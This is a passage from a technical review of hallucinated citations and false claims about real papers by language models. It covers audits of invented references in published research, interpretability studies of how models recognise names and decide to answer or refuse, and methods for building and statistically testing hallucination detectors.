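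Onweller and colleagues found much lower support rates for leading commercial models, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini and 48% for the larger GPT-5.4 to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the gap with Jeong's results probably comes from Onweller and colleagues' strict scoring, which failed a claim even if the source was only unclear about it. Their software also assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some of the failures may concern sentences that the model never attached the citation to.

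When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Throughout, at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine too many of them. If so, these errors come from mishandling text in the prompt rather than from faulty recall, and we can infer little from them about how often a model misremembers a famous paper.

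### Invented references in published papers

Authors now paste some of these references into their own work. The largest audits cover millions of papers, and their estimates of the scale differ, but all show the numbers rising quickly.

Topaz and colleagues also audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter to *The Lancet* and, according to Badalova and Mayr, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

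Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references and counted those that matched nothing. Until late 2022, a fairly stable share went unmatched because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. They treated that share as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.39% on arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). They estimate that there were about 147,000 invented references across the four collections in 2025.

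The two biomedical estimates are far apart. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz and colleagues verified 97.1 million references and found that the fabrication rate reached 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At about 39 verified references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the PubMed Central figure. Topaz and colleagues' estimate may be too low because they counted only references that passed a series of filters, which may have removed real fabrications. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be too high because they counted an excess of unmatched titles, which would include the effect of any other cause that grew after 2022. However, their method misses real titles with invented authors, and they consider their figures a lower bound.

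Smaller audits outside medicine also show a rise:

- **Computational linguistics.** Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025. An audit of 17,842 papers from the same conferences puts the increase at 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.
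- **Machine learning.** The company GPTZero found 100 invented references in more than 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, as *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports. Each paper had passed three to five reviewers.
- **Computing education.** Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 of their 464 candidates, in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, the one conference with complete data for both years, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

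Zhao and colleagues also looked at the names on invented references in the arXiv papers. These names were 22% less likely than those on real references to match a known researcher, but the researchers they did match had on average 69% more publications than those named on comparable real references. An invented reference can therefore contain a very familiar name. A familiarity signal would catch fabrications more easily in a test where every invented paper has invented authors, like the one by Harlow and Venter, than it would in practice.

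### What a test can take from these rates

These rates can be used to build realistic mixes of errors, and the choice of mix can greatly change a detector's score. A detector that flags every invented work and nothing else would score very differently on two such mixes. Of 1,000 references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes from memory, five at a time, about 895 contain an error and 542 have a wrong title, so the detector would catch 61% of the faulty references if all the wrong titles belong to invented works. Of 1,000 citations like those Jeong collected, about 7 lead nowhere and 158 lead to a paper that doesn't support the claim, so it would catch 4% of the errors, or 6% if the second judge is right.

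Human writing is closer to the second case. If medical authors still make major errors in 8% of quotations, then by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, PubMed Central articles from 2025 contain about 30 major quotation errors for every invented reference. By the *Lancet* figures, the ratio is about 600 to one. These ratios are rough because one rate counts quotations and the other counts references. But even at the lower ratio, most of the errors that a tool for checking published papers would need to catch are false claims about real sources.

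A test set doesn't need to match any of these mixes. If only 7 of 1,000 items were invented works, a researcher could hardly measure a detector's performance on them. It makes more sense to collect enough items of each class, score each class separately, and then use published rates to estimate how the detector would perform in a given setting. Because those rates are so uncertain, the calculation should use a range of them, such as 2% to 26% for major errors in medical articles.

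None of these rates can be used as the error rate of the model under test. The medical figures describe people who could open the source. Audits of published papers count only the errors that authors, editors and reviewers failed to remove, and exclude correct model output and unpublished text. Even one model's rate changes with the prompt, the number of references and the amount of searching.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* and Naboulsi's study give no rate for unsupported claims, and the models that Jeong and Onweller and colleagues tested could search. None of these studies shows the rate that matters most here, which is how often a current model working from memory says something false about a real, famous paper. A researcher would have to measure this by sampling the model's answers under the intended prompt and comparing each claim with its source. With 500 claims and a true rate near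 8%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points, and the sample would contain about 40 natural errors to use in the test.

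## How a model recognises a name, and why that predicts a gap

A model that answers from memory has to recognise the entity named in the prompt and then retrieve the fact it needs. Researchers have traced parts of both processes. Recognition seems to start first, and it influences whether the model answers, so a model may commit to answering a question about a famous paper before it has found the relevant fact.

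### Three steps from a name to a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the missing attribute. The study used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which that model completed correctly.

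To see where information travels, they stopped the last token from drawing on chosen earlier tokens for several layers in a row, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Together with tests of what the activations encode, the results suggest three steps:

1. **Early layers enrich the subject.** The activations at the last token of the name come to encode many facts about it. When Geva and colleagues converted these activations back into words, "Iron Man" produced "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", among others. In later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it.
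2. **Middle layers bring the relation to the last token.** Blocking the words outside the subject cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.
3. **Upper layers extract the attribute.** The last token now encodes what the sentence asks for, and it draws the matching fact from the enriched name. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%.

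Extraction does more than copy the most prominent fact. In GPT-2, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the words the subject's activations favoured, and attention moved it to first place. Geva and colleagues saw this in 68% of GPT-2's queries, so the account doesn't cover every correct answer.

Cheang and colleagues summarise the middle step as carrying information about the subject, rather than the relation, to the last token. Both kinds of information reach the last token, but information about the relation gets there first. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that some information about the subject reaches the words of the relation before it reaches the last token, so the process is more complicated than the three steps imply.

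A model can associate dozens of facts with a name and still lack the one needed to answer a question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on 557 factual questions about entities such as universities, museums and bridges. Models knew the entities' names better than they knew dates such as founding years, and this gap was wider for more prominent entities. This is probably because each fact has to appear often enough in training to be learned, however famous its subject is. Models should therefore often recognise a name but lack a particular fact about it.

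### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a model's activations usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so inspecting the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites activations in a form people can interpret more easily. It computes

a = f(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

where x is the model's list of activations at one layer and token, and a is a much longer list. The function f sets most entries of a to zero. Each entry is a latent, and each active latent adds its own fixed pattern, a row of W_dec, to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

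‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many latents, with λ setting the balance. Because the network must describe each token with only a few latents, a single latent often responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers identify the concept from the text that activates the latent. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder needs no labelled examples.

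Researchers can also use latents in an experiment called steering. While the model is running, they replace x with x + αd, where d is the latent's pattern and α sets the strength of the change. If the model's answers change in the expected way, the pattern probably influences its behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

### Latents for known and unknown names

The components that respond to "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" are latents of this kind. Ferrando and colleagues found them in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They used the names of nearly 35,000 players, films, cities and songs, which they had tried to sort into known and unknown. For each latent, they calculated how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference as its separation score. A latent that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones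 would score 0.85.

They wanted latents that respond to recognition in general rather than to, say, famous basketball players. So they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four entity types, and excluded any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latents worked for all four types. In the 2-billion-parameter model, separation peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best latents also lay in the middle layers of the 9-billion-parameter model and of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

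One check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "known" latent fired on only 6% to 22% of the titles, depending on the model. The "unknown" latent fired on 76% in Llama but only 53% and 55% in the two Gemma models. Some titles may have appeared in earlier text, but the result suggests that the absence of an "unknown" signal is weak evidence that a model recognises a name.

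Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat versions of the models, which developers had trained to decline some questions they can't answer. In the smaller Gemma model, boosting the "unknown" latent raised the refusal rate for questions about unknown entities to almost 100% and also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the latent's pattern from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals.

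Boosting the "known" latent had less effect. It made the model invent an answer to a question about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown, which the model had previously refused to answer. But across the test questions, refusals fell only slightly, and in Llama they did not fall at all. The evidence that an "unknown" signal causes refusal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a "known" signal causes invention.

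The pushes were also large, about twice the overall size of the activations at the steered layers. Steering this strong can damage an answer as well as redirect it. Without steering, the smaller Gemma model answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born in Berlin. With a moderate push towards "unknown", it refused to answer, and with stronger pushes it wrote about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart.

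Recognition also affects retrieval. In the smaller Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues identified attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention step) that extract attributes from names. Two important ones are in layers 18 and 20, well after the layer where recognition peaks. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the "unknown" latent reduced their attention to a known name, and boosting the "known" latent increased their attention to an unknown one. The effect was less consistent in the larger Gemma model, where the top "unknown" latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons.

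### A latent that tracks wrong answers

If name recognition were a model's only internal signal of what it knows, its activations would differ little between right and wrong answers about equally familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence of a further signal. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they left out refusals and compared correct with incorrect answers about films, cities and songs. They used activations from a token between the question and the answer, where the model has processed the relation as well as the name.

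They looked for the latent whose average activation differed most between correct and incorrect answers, relative to its variability, across all three entity types. The best latent distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

This is some evidence against the idea that the latent tracks only familiarity. But the AUROC of 0.73 covers questions about known and unknown entities together, and models make more mistakes about unknown ones, so a latent that responded only to unfamiliar names would also do better than chance. To rule that out, a researcher would have to calculate the AUROC within a group of equally familiar entities.

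### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how recognising a name affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers or refuses. The researchers built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features that play much the same role as latents. They traced which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt, then changed some of those features in the original model to check the effects they had traced.

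The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and it declined to answer when asked which sport he plays. The refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that are active whenever a user addresses the assistant. Refusal therefore seems to be the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated others that they labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Boosting the "known" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the same features on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

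The circuit can misfire. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. The guess is reasonable because Karpathy works on deep learning, but like the Bahdanau sentence, it is a misattribution. Both the researcher and the paper are real. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous coauthor of theirs, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

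In the Karpathy case, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active and suppressed the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly, the model eventually refused. They suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly guessed that it could name one of his papers.

But the "known" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. That might be because Karpathy is less famous, or because the features also reflected the model's lack of a paper to retrieve. These explanations differ on whether an internal signal could catch the error, and one example isn't enough to choose between them.

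The circuit is also only partly established. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. A small replication on a forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found no compact recognition circuit in the smaller Gemma base model. Switching off 4,697 features specific to the Jordan prompt cut the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but switching off the same number of random features did about as much damage. That model was not trained to refuse, and the replication used a different kind of feature, so the replication casts doubt on how general the circuit is rather than on the result for Claude.

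### The familiarity prediction

Together, these findings suggest how a model could make a confident error about a famous entity. The model recognises the name in its early and middle layers, which suppresses the default refusal and directs more attention to the name. The upper layers then extract the requested fact or, if it is missing, something else the model associates with the name, such as layer normalisation for the Transformer paper. With the refusal already suppressed, little stops the model from giving that answer. An uncertainty signal that tracks recognition would be as low for this error as for a correct answer.

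Cheang and colleagues provide the most direct support for this. They gave Llama 3 8B and a similar model from Mistral more than 12,000 factual prompts and blocked the flow of information from the subject to the last token. If blocking changed the predictions for a wrong answer by more than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that the model had drawn on what it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. They then corrupted the activations at the subject and at the last token, one layer at a time. Associated hallucinations depended on the same places in the network as correct answers did, while unassociated ones depended on them much less. Some of this similarity follows from how they sorted the errors, but the corruption tests were separate from that step.

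Models' descriptions of their own knowledge also seem to follow fame. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two entities they recognised better. Among entities that a model demonstrably knew, its rankings correlated at about 0.6 with how widely other models knew the name, and at about 0 with its own record of answers. The models almost never ranked an invented name above one they knew. Judging a name on its own may be harder. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise between 14% and 20% of made-up names. However, both papers tested what models write, and activations may carry information that does not appear in the answer.

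### The rival prediction

The other possibility is that a model's activations also reflect how well it has recalled the particular fact. In Geva and colleagues' account, extraction usually raises one attribute far above its competitors. If the model never learned the attribute, no candidate may stand out, and the activations at the last token could show this. An uncertainty signal read from those activations might then rise even for a famous name. The model would still answer wrongly, because recognising the name would have switched off the refusal, but the signal could detect the error.

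The latent that Ferrando and colleagues linked to wrong answers fits this prediction, as does the weaker activity of the "known" features for Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the "known answer" features appear to respond to more than familiar names, but they do not settle how the model determines whether it knows an answer. They expect more advanced models to track their own knowledge in more sophisticated ways. The internal studies described here used models from 2024 or earlier, so they may understate what the leading models of 2026 can register.

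Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, whose names give a model nothing to recall. The questions covered 15 relations, such as the country of a landmark or the chief executive of a company, with 200 invented subjects for each. The relation greatly affected whether the models answered, though it should have made little difference if name recognition alone decided this.

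Lu and colleagues estimated how closely a single formula, o = Ws + b, converts the activations for a subject, s, into those for the right answer, o. The formula fitted some relations well, such as a landmark's country, and others less well, such as a company's chief executive. The better it fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of refusing, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

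So the relation does influence whether a model answers, as the rival prediction requires. But Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because models answer more readily when they can easily produce something plausible, which they may be able to do without having learned the fact. The evidence is a correlation across 15 relations, and they did not intervene on the models to test the cause. If they are right, a signal could vary with the relation and still miss a plausible false claim.

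The rival prediction is also weakest for errors like the layer-normalisation sentence, where the model may recall a strong but wrong association, and more promising where the model recalls nothing in particular. Cheang and colleagues' figures suggest that the second case is common even with popular subjects. In the most popular of three groups, Llama answered 52% of questions correctly, while 14% of its answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones, so about seven in ten errors were unassociated. But that share depends on a strict threshold. An error counted as associated only if it relied on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and many correct answers would also fail that test.

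### What would favour each prediction

Some comparisons can't separate the two predictions. A language model of this type processes text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The true sentence about the Transformer and the false one about layer normalisation are identical up to the word "introduced", so they must get the same score from any signal read by that point. The predictions differ for signals read after the claim and for questions that ask for different facts about the same name.

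Suppose a model recalls who wrote a famous paper but not where it was published, and a researcher asks about both. If the model's uncertainty signal tracks only how familiar the paper is, the two questions should get similar scores, even after the model has processed the whole question. If the signal also tracks whether the model recalls the answer, the question about the venue should get a higher uncertainty score.

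One pair of questions isn't enough, because venues may be harder to recall than authors in general. A signal could be high for every venue question, whether or not the model knows the answer. A better comparison uses only venue questions, about many equally familiar papers, and tests whether the signal separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If a signal that separates invented names from famous ones almost perfectly had an AUROC near 0.5 on this test, that would favour the familiarity prediction. An AUROC well above 0.5 would favour the rival prediction, especially if it were higher for a reading taken after the question than for one taken at the name.

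True statements about obscure papers provide a check from the other direction. A familiarity signal should flag them, but a signal that tracks recall should stay lower whenever the model has in fact learned the fact. The predictions for each kind of item are:

| Item | If the signal tracks only familiarity | If it also tracks recall of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| True claim about a famous paper | Low | Low |
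| False claim about a famous paper, nothing specific recalled | Low | High |
| False claim about a famous paper, strong wrong association | Low | Probably low |
| True claim about an obscure paper, fact recalled | High | Lower |
| Claim about an invented paper | High | High |

The third row means both predictions could be partly right, because a signal might catch errors where the model retrieved nothing but miss those where it retrieved the wrong thing. Researchers would therefore need to score the two kinds of error separately, and could sort them with Cheang and colleagues' blocking test. A low score on a test containing only misleading associations, like the layer-normalisation claim, would not show that the signal misses every error about a familiar name.

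## Which signals to measure and where to read them

To test the two predictions, a researcher has to choose a score, a token at which to compute it and, for a probe, the examples to train it on. Some combinations of these choices can't detect a false claim about a famous paper, whatever the model's activations contain.

### Scores from a single pass

The linear probe, σ(w · h + b), takes almost no computation to run. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, it adds about 4,096 multiplications per token to the billions the model already performs. Producing the labels takes far more resources. Obeso and colleagues had a commercial language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers. They tested this procedure on paraphrased Wikipedia passages in which they had planted errors. The procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8%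 of the unchanged entities.

Brzezinka tested two scores that need no training. His starting idea was that recalling a fact activates a few neurons strongly, while inventing one activates many neurons weakly. A neuron here is one entry in the list of numbers that a layer computes while it transforms each token separately. If a_i is the activation of neuron i, its share of the layer's activity is

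p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j²

and the two scores, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy, are

IPR = Σ_i p_i²

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Here are both scores for two layers with only four neurons each, using natural logarithms:

| Layer | Activations | Shares | IPR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 3, −1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Spread out | 2, 2, −2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

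Concentrated activity gives a higher IPR and a lower entropy. The effective number of active neurons, measured as 1/IPR, is 1.7 for the concentrated layer and 4 for the other.

In real models, a handful of neurons take enormous values on almost any input and would dominate both scores, so Brzezinka capped activations at the 99th percentile. Capping at the 95th percentile instead lowered the entropy's AUROC for famous against invented athletes from about 0.94 to 0.51 at layer 22 of the smallest model, although another layer still reached 0.91. He also reports AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger, so a score that ranks items backwards with an AUROC of 0.30 is reported as 0.70. Anyone using such a score has to fix the cap, the layer and the direction beforehand.

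First-token entropy comes from the model's output rather than its activations. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer:

H = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v)

where P(v) is the probability of token v. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score is nearly free. However, it mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always credits layer normalisation to Ba and colleagues may still split its probability between starting with "The", "Layer" and "Jimmy".

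In longer answers, a better place to measure entropy is the first token of the name or number in question. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that entropy works best at the first token of a false passage and less well at later ones. This is probably because the start of a name largely determines the rest. After "Bahd", for example, few tokens are likely to come next.

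### Scores from several answers

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers to the same question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the method, which Farquhar and colleagues developed:

1. Sample N answers, usually between 5 and 10.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if a second language model judges that each implies the other.
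3. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ_k (n_k / N) log(n_k / N), where n_k is the number of answers in group k.

Suppose that ten answers to "Who introduced layer normalisation?" name Ba and colleagues eight times and Vaswani and colleagues twice. The semantic entropy is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or 0.50. Five different answers appearing twice each would give 1.61. Ten answers that all name Vaswani and colleagues would give 0, the same as ten correct answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that semantic entropy provides little evidence when the same wrong meaning repeats. Semantic entropy should therefore miss errors caused by strong wrong associations, which may also mislead the internal signals.

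The score is also for the question as a whole, so in the example the eight right answers and the two wrong ones all get 0.50.

Sampling takes 5 to 10 times as much computation per question. Grouping the answers adds to this, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each of which needs a check in both directions. Kossen and colleagues describe a procedure that compares each new answer only with the existing groups, so it needs fewer checks when the answers agree. Semantic entropy is still a useful comparison for the internal signals because it works on any model that answers questions, including commercial ones whose activations outsiders can't see.

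Kossen and colleagues tried to get the same information from a single pass. For each training question, they saved the model's activations, sampled ten answers and computed the semantic entropy. They divided the questions into a low group and a high group at the threshold that minimises

Σ_low (H − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H − mean_high)²

and trained a linear probe to predict the group. The training needs questions but no correct answers, and the finished probe is as cheap as any other linear probe.

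Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would treat a consistently wrong answer as safe, because questions that the model answers consistently are labelled as low entropy. The probe can also learn shortcuts. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes did very well on a biomedical dataset, even in early layers, and suspect that the probes recognised yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers. In a later comparison of detectors, *PARALLAX* (2026), semantic entropy probes scored near chance on every dataset. They are worth including in a test, but their failure alone would be weak evidence about what the activations contain.

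### The name, the end of the prompt and the claim

The last token of a name is a natural place to measure recognition, because the model has by then processed the whole name and whatever came before it. Brzezinka's scores separated famous from invented athletes slightly better there than at the last token of the prompt. He still based his main results on the last token of the prompt, because a rare string of letters can produce unusual activations just by being rare, and he expected this to matter less a few tokens later.

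By the end of the prompt, the model has also processed the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from this point in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the model's upcoming answer would be correct.

The claim itself appears only in the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, located the "exact answer tokens", meaning those whose change would make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. In a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, these are the tokens of "Hartford". The researchers trained probes at several positions and compared them on trivia questions:

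| Position | AUROC, Mistral 7B Instruct | AUROC, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Last token of the whole response | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Reading a signal at the end of the response assumes that the model carries the information that far. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises this assumption and recommends reading at the token that completes the claim.

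In "Vaswani and colleagues introduced layer normalisation", the error is complete only at the last token of "normalisation". The Bahdanau sentence also names the authors first, and it becomes false only when it credits them with the Transformer. If a reference starts with the title, the error appears only at the authors' names. A signal for mixed references therefore has to cover whichever comes later, the names or the title.

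When a name or term spans several tokens, Obeso and colleagues use the highest score among them, because only some of the tokens may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Longer spans are more likely to produce a high score by chance, so true and false claims should have similar lengths.

A score computed at the answer may still depend mostly on the question, or on the answer's wording. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the key words of the question to all later tokens, then checked whether a probe's classification of the answer changed. The answers for which it changed were more often correct and tended to concern more popular entities. For the rest, the classification stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question entirely, so the probe must have relied on the answer alone.

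For famous papers, a probe's output probably depends on information passed from the name to the claim. That information may concern whether the claim is true or only how famous the paper is. A useful control is to score every claim again with the name removed. If the probe still separates true claims from false ones, it is responding to their wording.

### What a reading before the answer can predict

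When a model samples its answer, it may name Ba on one run and Vaswani on another, but a score computed from the prompt alone is the same both times. Such a score can't do better than chance at ranking wrong answers to the same question above right ones.

A signal read before the model answers can still predict how often the model errs. Suppose a model gets question A wrong 80% of the time and question B wrong 10% of the time, and a signal always gives A the higher score. With equal numbers of answers to the two questions, the signal's AUROC is 0.85. No signal read before the answers could do better, because the model gives both right and wrong answers to each question.

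This limit applies when a researcher writes the true and false claims and appends them to the same prompt. If the model instead generates the answer by always picking its most probable token, the limit doesn't apply, because the prompt then determines the answer.

A high AUROC across many questions may therefore show only that the signal tracks question difficulty. Kirin (2026) tested this with logic puzzles in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. On 1,164 further puzzles, a baseline that used token probabilities and simple features of the puzzle did about as well as the probe. Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. The first 48 tokens differed between the two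 answers, so the probe could score them differently. It scored the right one higher 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Kirin also found a mistake in earlier versions of this experiment, in which the probe read everything up to the line marked "final answer". In 56% of one set of answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer rather than predicting one. Anyone who reports a reading "before the answer" should check whether the text up to that point already states the answer.

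### Which errors to train on

A probe trained only to detect invented entities can succeed by learning whether an entity is familiar to the model. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors state a false relation between real entities, so there is no single invented entity to detect. They also labeled an entity as hallucinated if the search either contradicted it or found too little information, so some obscure real entities were probably labeled as invented.

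Training only on false claims about familiar papers removes this shortcut, since every name is familiar. If the probe still fails on new claims of the same kind, the choice of training errors can't be the reason. Cheang and colleagues trained this way on 1,000 associated hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers. The drawback is the work of checking enough claims against their sources.

Training a detector on both classes can make each one harder to detect. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture, their probes' AUROC on unassociated hallucinations dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.8. A pooled probe's overall score can also be misleading. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a detector called ReDeEP on a dataset that combines three tasks. For one model, ReDeEP's AUROC was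 0.73 overall but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on the separate tasks.

This was because 86% of answers in one task contained hallucinations, compared with about half in the other two. A rule that flagged every answer from that task, without examining it, reached 0.71. A linear probe could also identify the task perfectly from the model's activations, so a trained detector could easily learn the same rule. A citation test would have the same problem if, for example, all the invented papers appeared in one prompt format and most of the correct ones in another.

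### A grid of training and test errors

Training a separate probe on each class of error and testing every probe on every class fixes this. In the grid below, true claims about familiar papers are the correct examples throughout. The last column treats true claims about obscure papers as errors, so a high AUROC there is a bad sign.

| Trained on | Tested on invented papers | Tested on false claims about familiar papers | Tested on true claims about obscure papers |
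|---|---|---|---|
| Invented papers | High if the set-up works | High only if the two kinds of error share a signal | High if the probe learned familiarity |
| False claims about familiar papers | High only if the two kinds of error share a signal | High if the probe can read such errors at this position | Near 0.5 if the probe tracks truth alone |
| Both | Shows the cost of mixing | Shows the cost of mixing | Shows how much the probe still relies on familiarity |

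The middle column matters most. If the probe trained on invented papers fails there and the one trained on false claims succeeds, the activations contain a usable signal, and the first probe failed because of its training labels. If both fail, a linear probe can't find a usable signal at that layer and token, and the next step is to try another position.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) summarises such grids with a "transfer gap", the average AUROC for training and testing on the same class minus the average for training on one class and testing on another. It's better to report every cell, because different patterns of transfer can produce the same gap. If the two same-class scores are 0.95 and 0.75, the gap is 0.15 whether the cross-class scores are both 0.70 or are 0.55 and 0.85. In the second case, training on one class transfers well and training on the other hardly transfers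 at all.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* contains a grid of this type for the five fields of a reference. Each probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on its own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. This suggests that errors in different fields produce different patterns in the activations. However, each probe was trained only on activations from its own field's tokens, so the probe for authors' names was tested on years without having been trained on any. This alone could explain some of the drop.

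Brzezinka ran into a similar problem with the wording of his prompts. In the worst case, a probe trained on cities had an AUROC of only 0.64 on athletes. The questions about cities began with "What is" and those about people with "Who is". When he used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers reached at least 0.999 on cities in every model. Probes trained on cities still reached only about 0.82 on writers in the two largest models, so wording explained much of the failure but not all.

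*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that probes trained on one question-answering dataset worked on two others. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), by contrast, the direction that separates wrong from right answers in one dataset was nearly unrelated to the direction in another. The paper attributes this to different types of hallucination rather than to differences in format. A comparison of invented papers with false claims should use the same prompt wording, layer and kind of token throughout, so that only the type of error changes.

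### Correcting for the choice of layer

Researchers usually compute a signal at every layer and report the best one. With 50 layers, even a useless signal has many chances to look good. If someone picks one layer in advance, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

where m and n are the numbers of wrong and correct items. For Brzezinka's 42 invented and 42 famous athletes, this is 0.063, so a useless score would stay below about 0.60 in 95% of tests. Picking the best of many layers raises that limit, and so does choosing between two scores or reversing a score that points the wrong way.

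A permutation test measures how high the best AUROC can get by luck. The researcher shuffles the labels, so that no real signal remains, and repeats the whole analysis, including training the probes and choosing the best layer. Brzezinka did this 10,000 times for IPR and entropy and 1,000 times for the probes. The best AUROC averaged about 0.65, and only 5% of rounds exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model and the signal. A best-layer AUROC of 0.70 from 84 items is therefore no evidence of a signal.

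The share of rounds that match or beat the real result gives a p-value,

p = (1 + number of rounds at or above the real score) / (1 + number of rounds)

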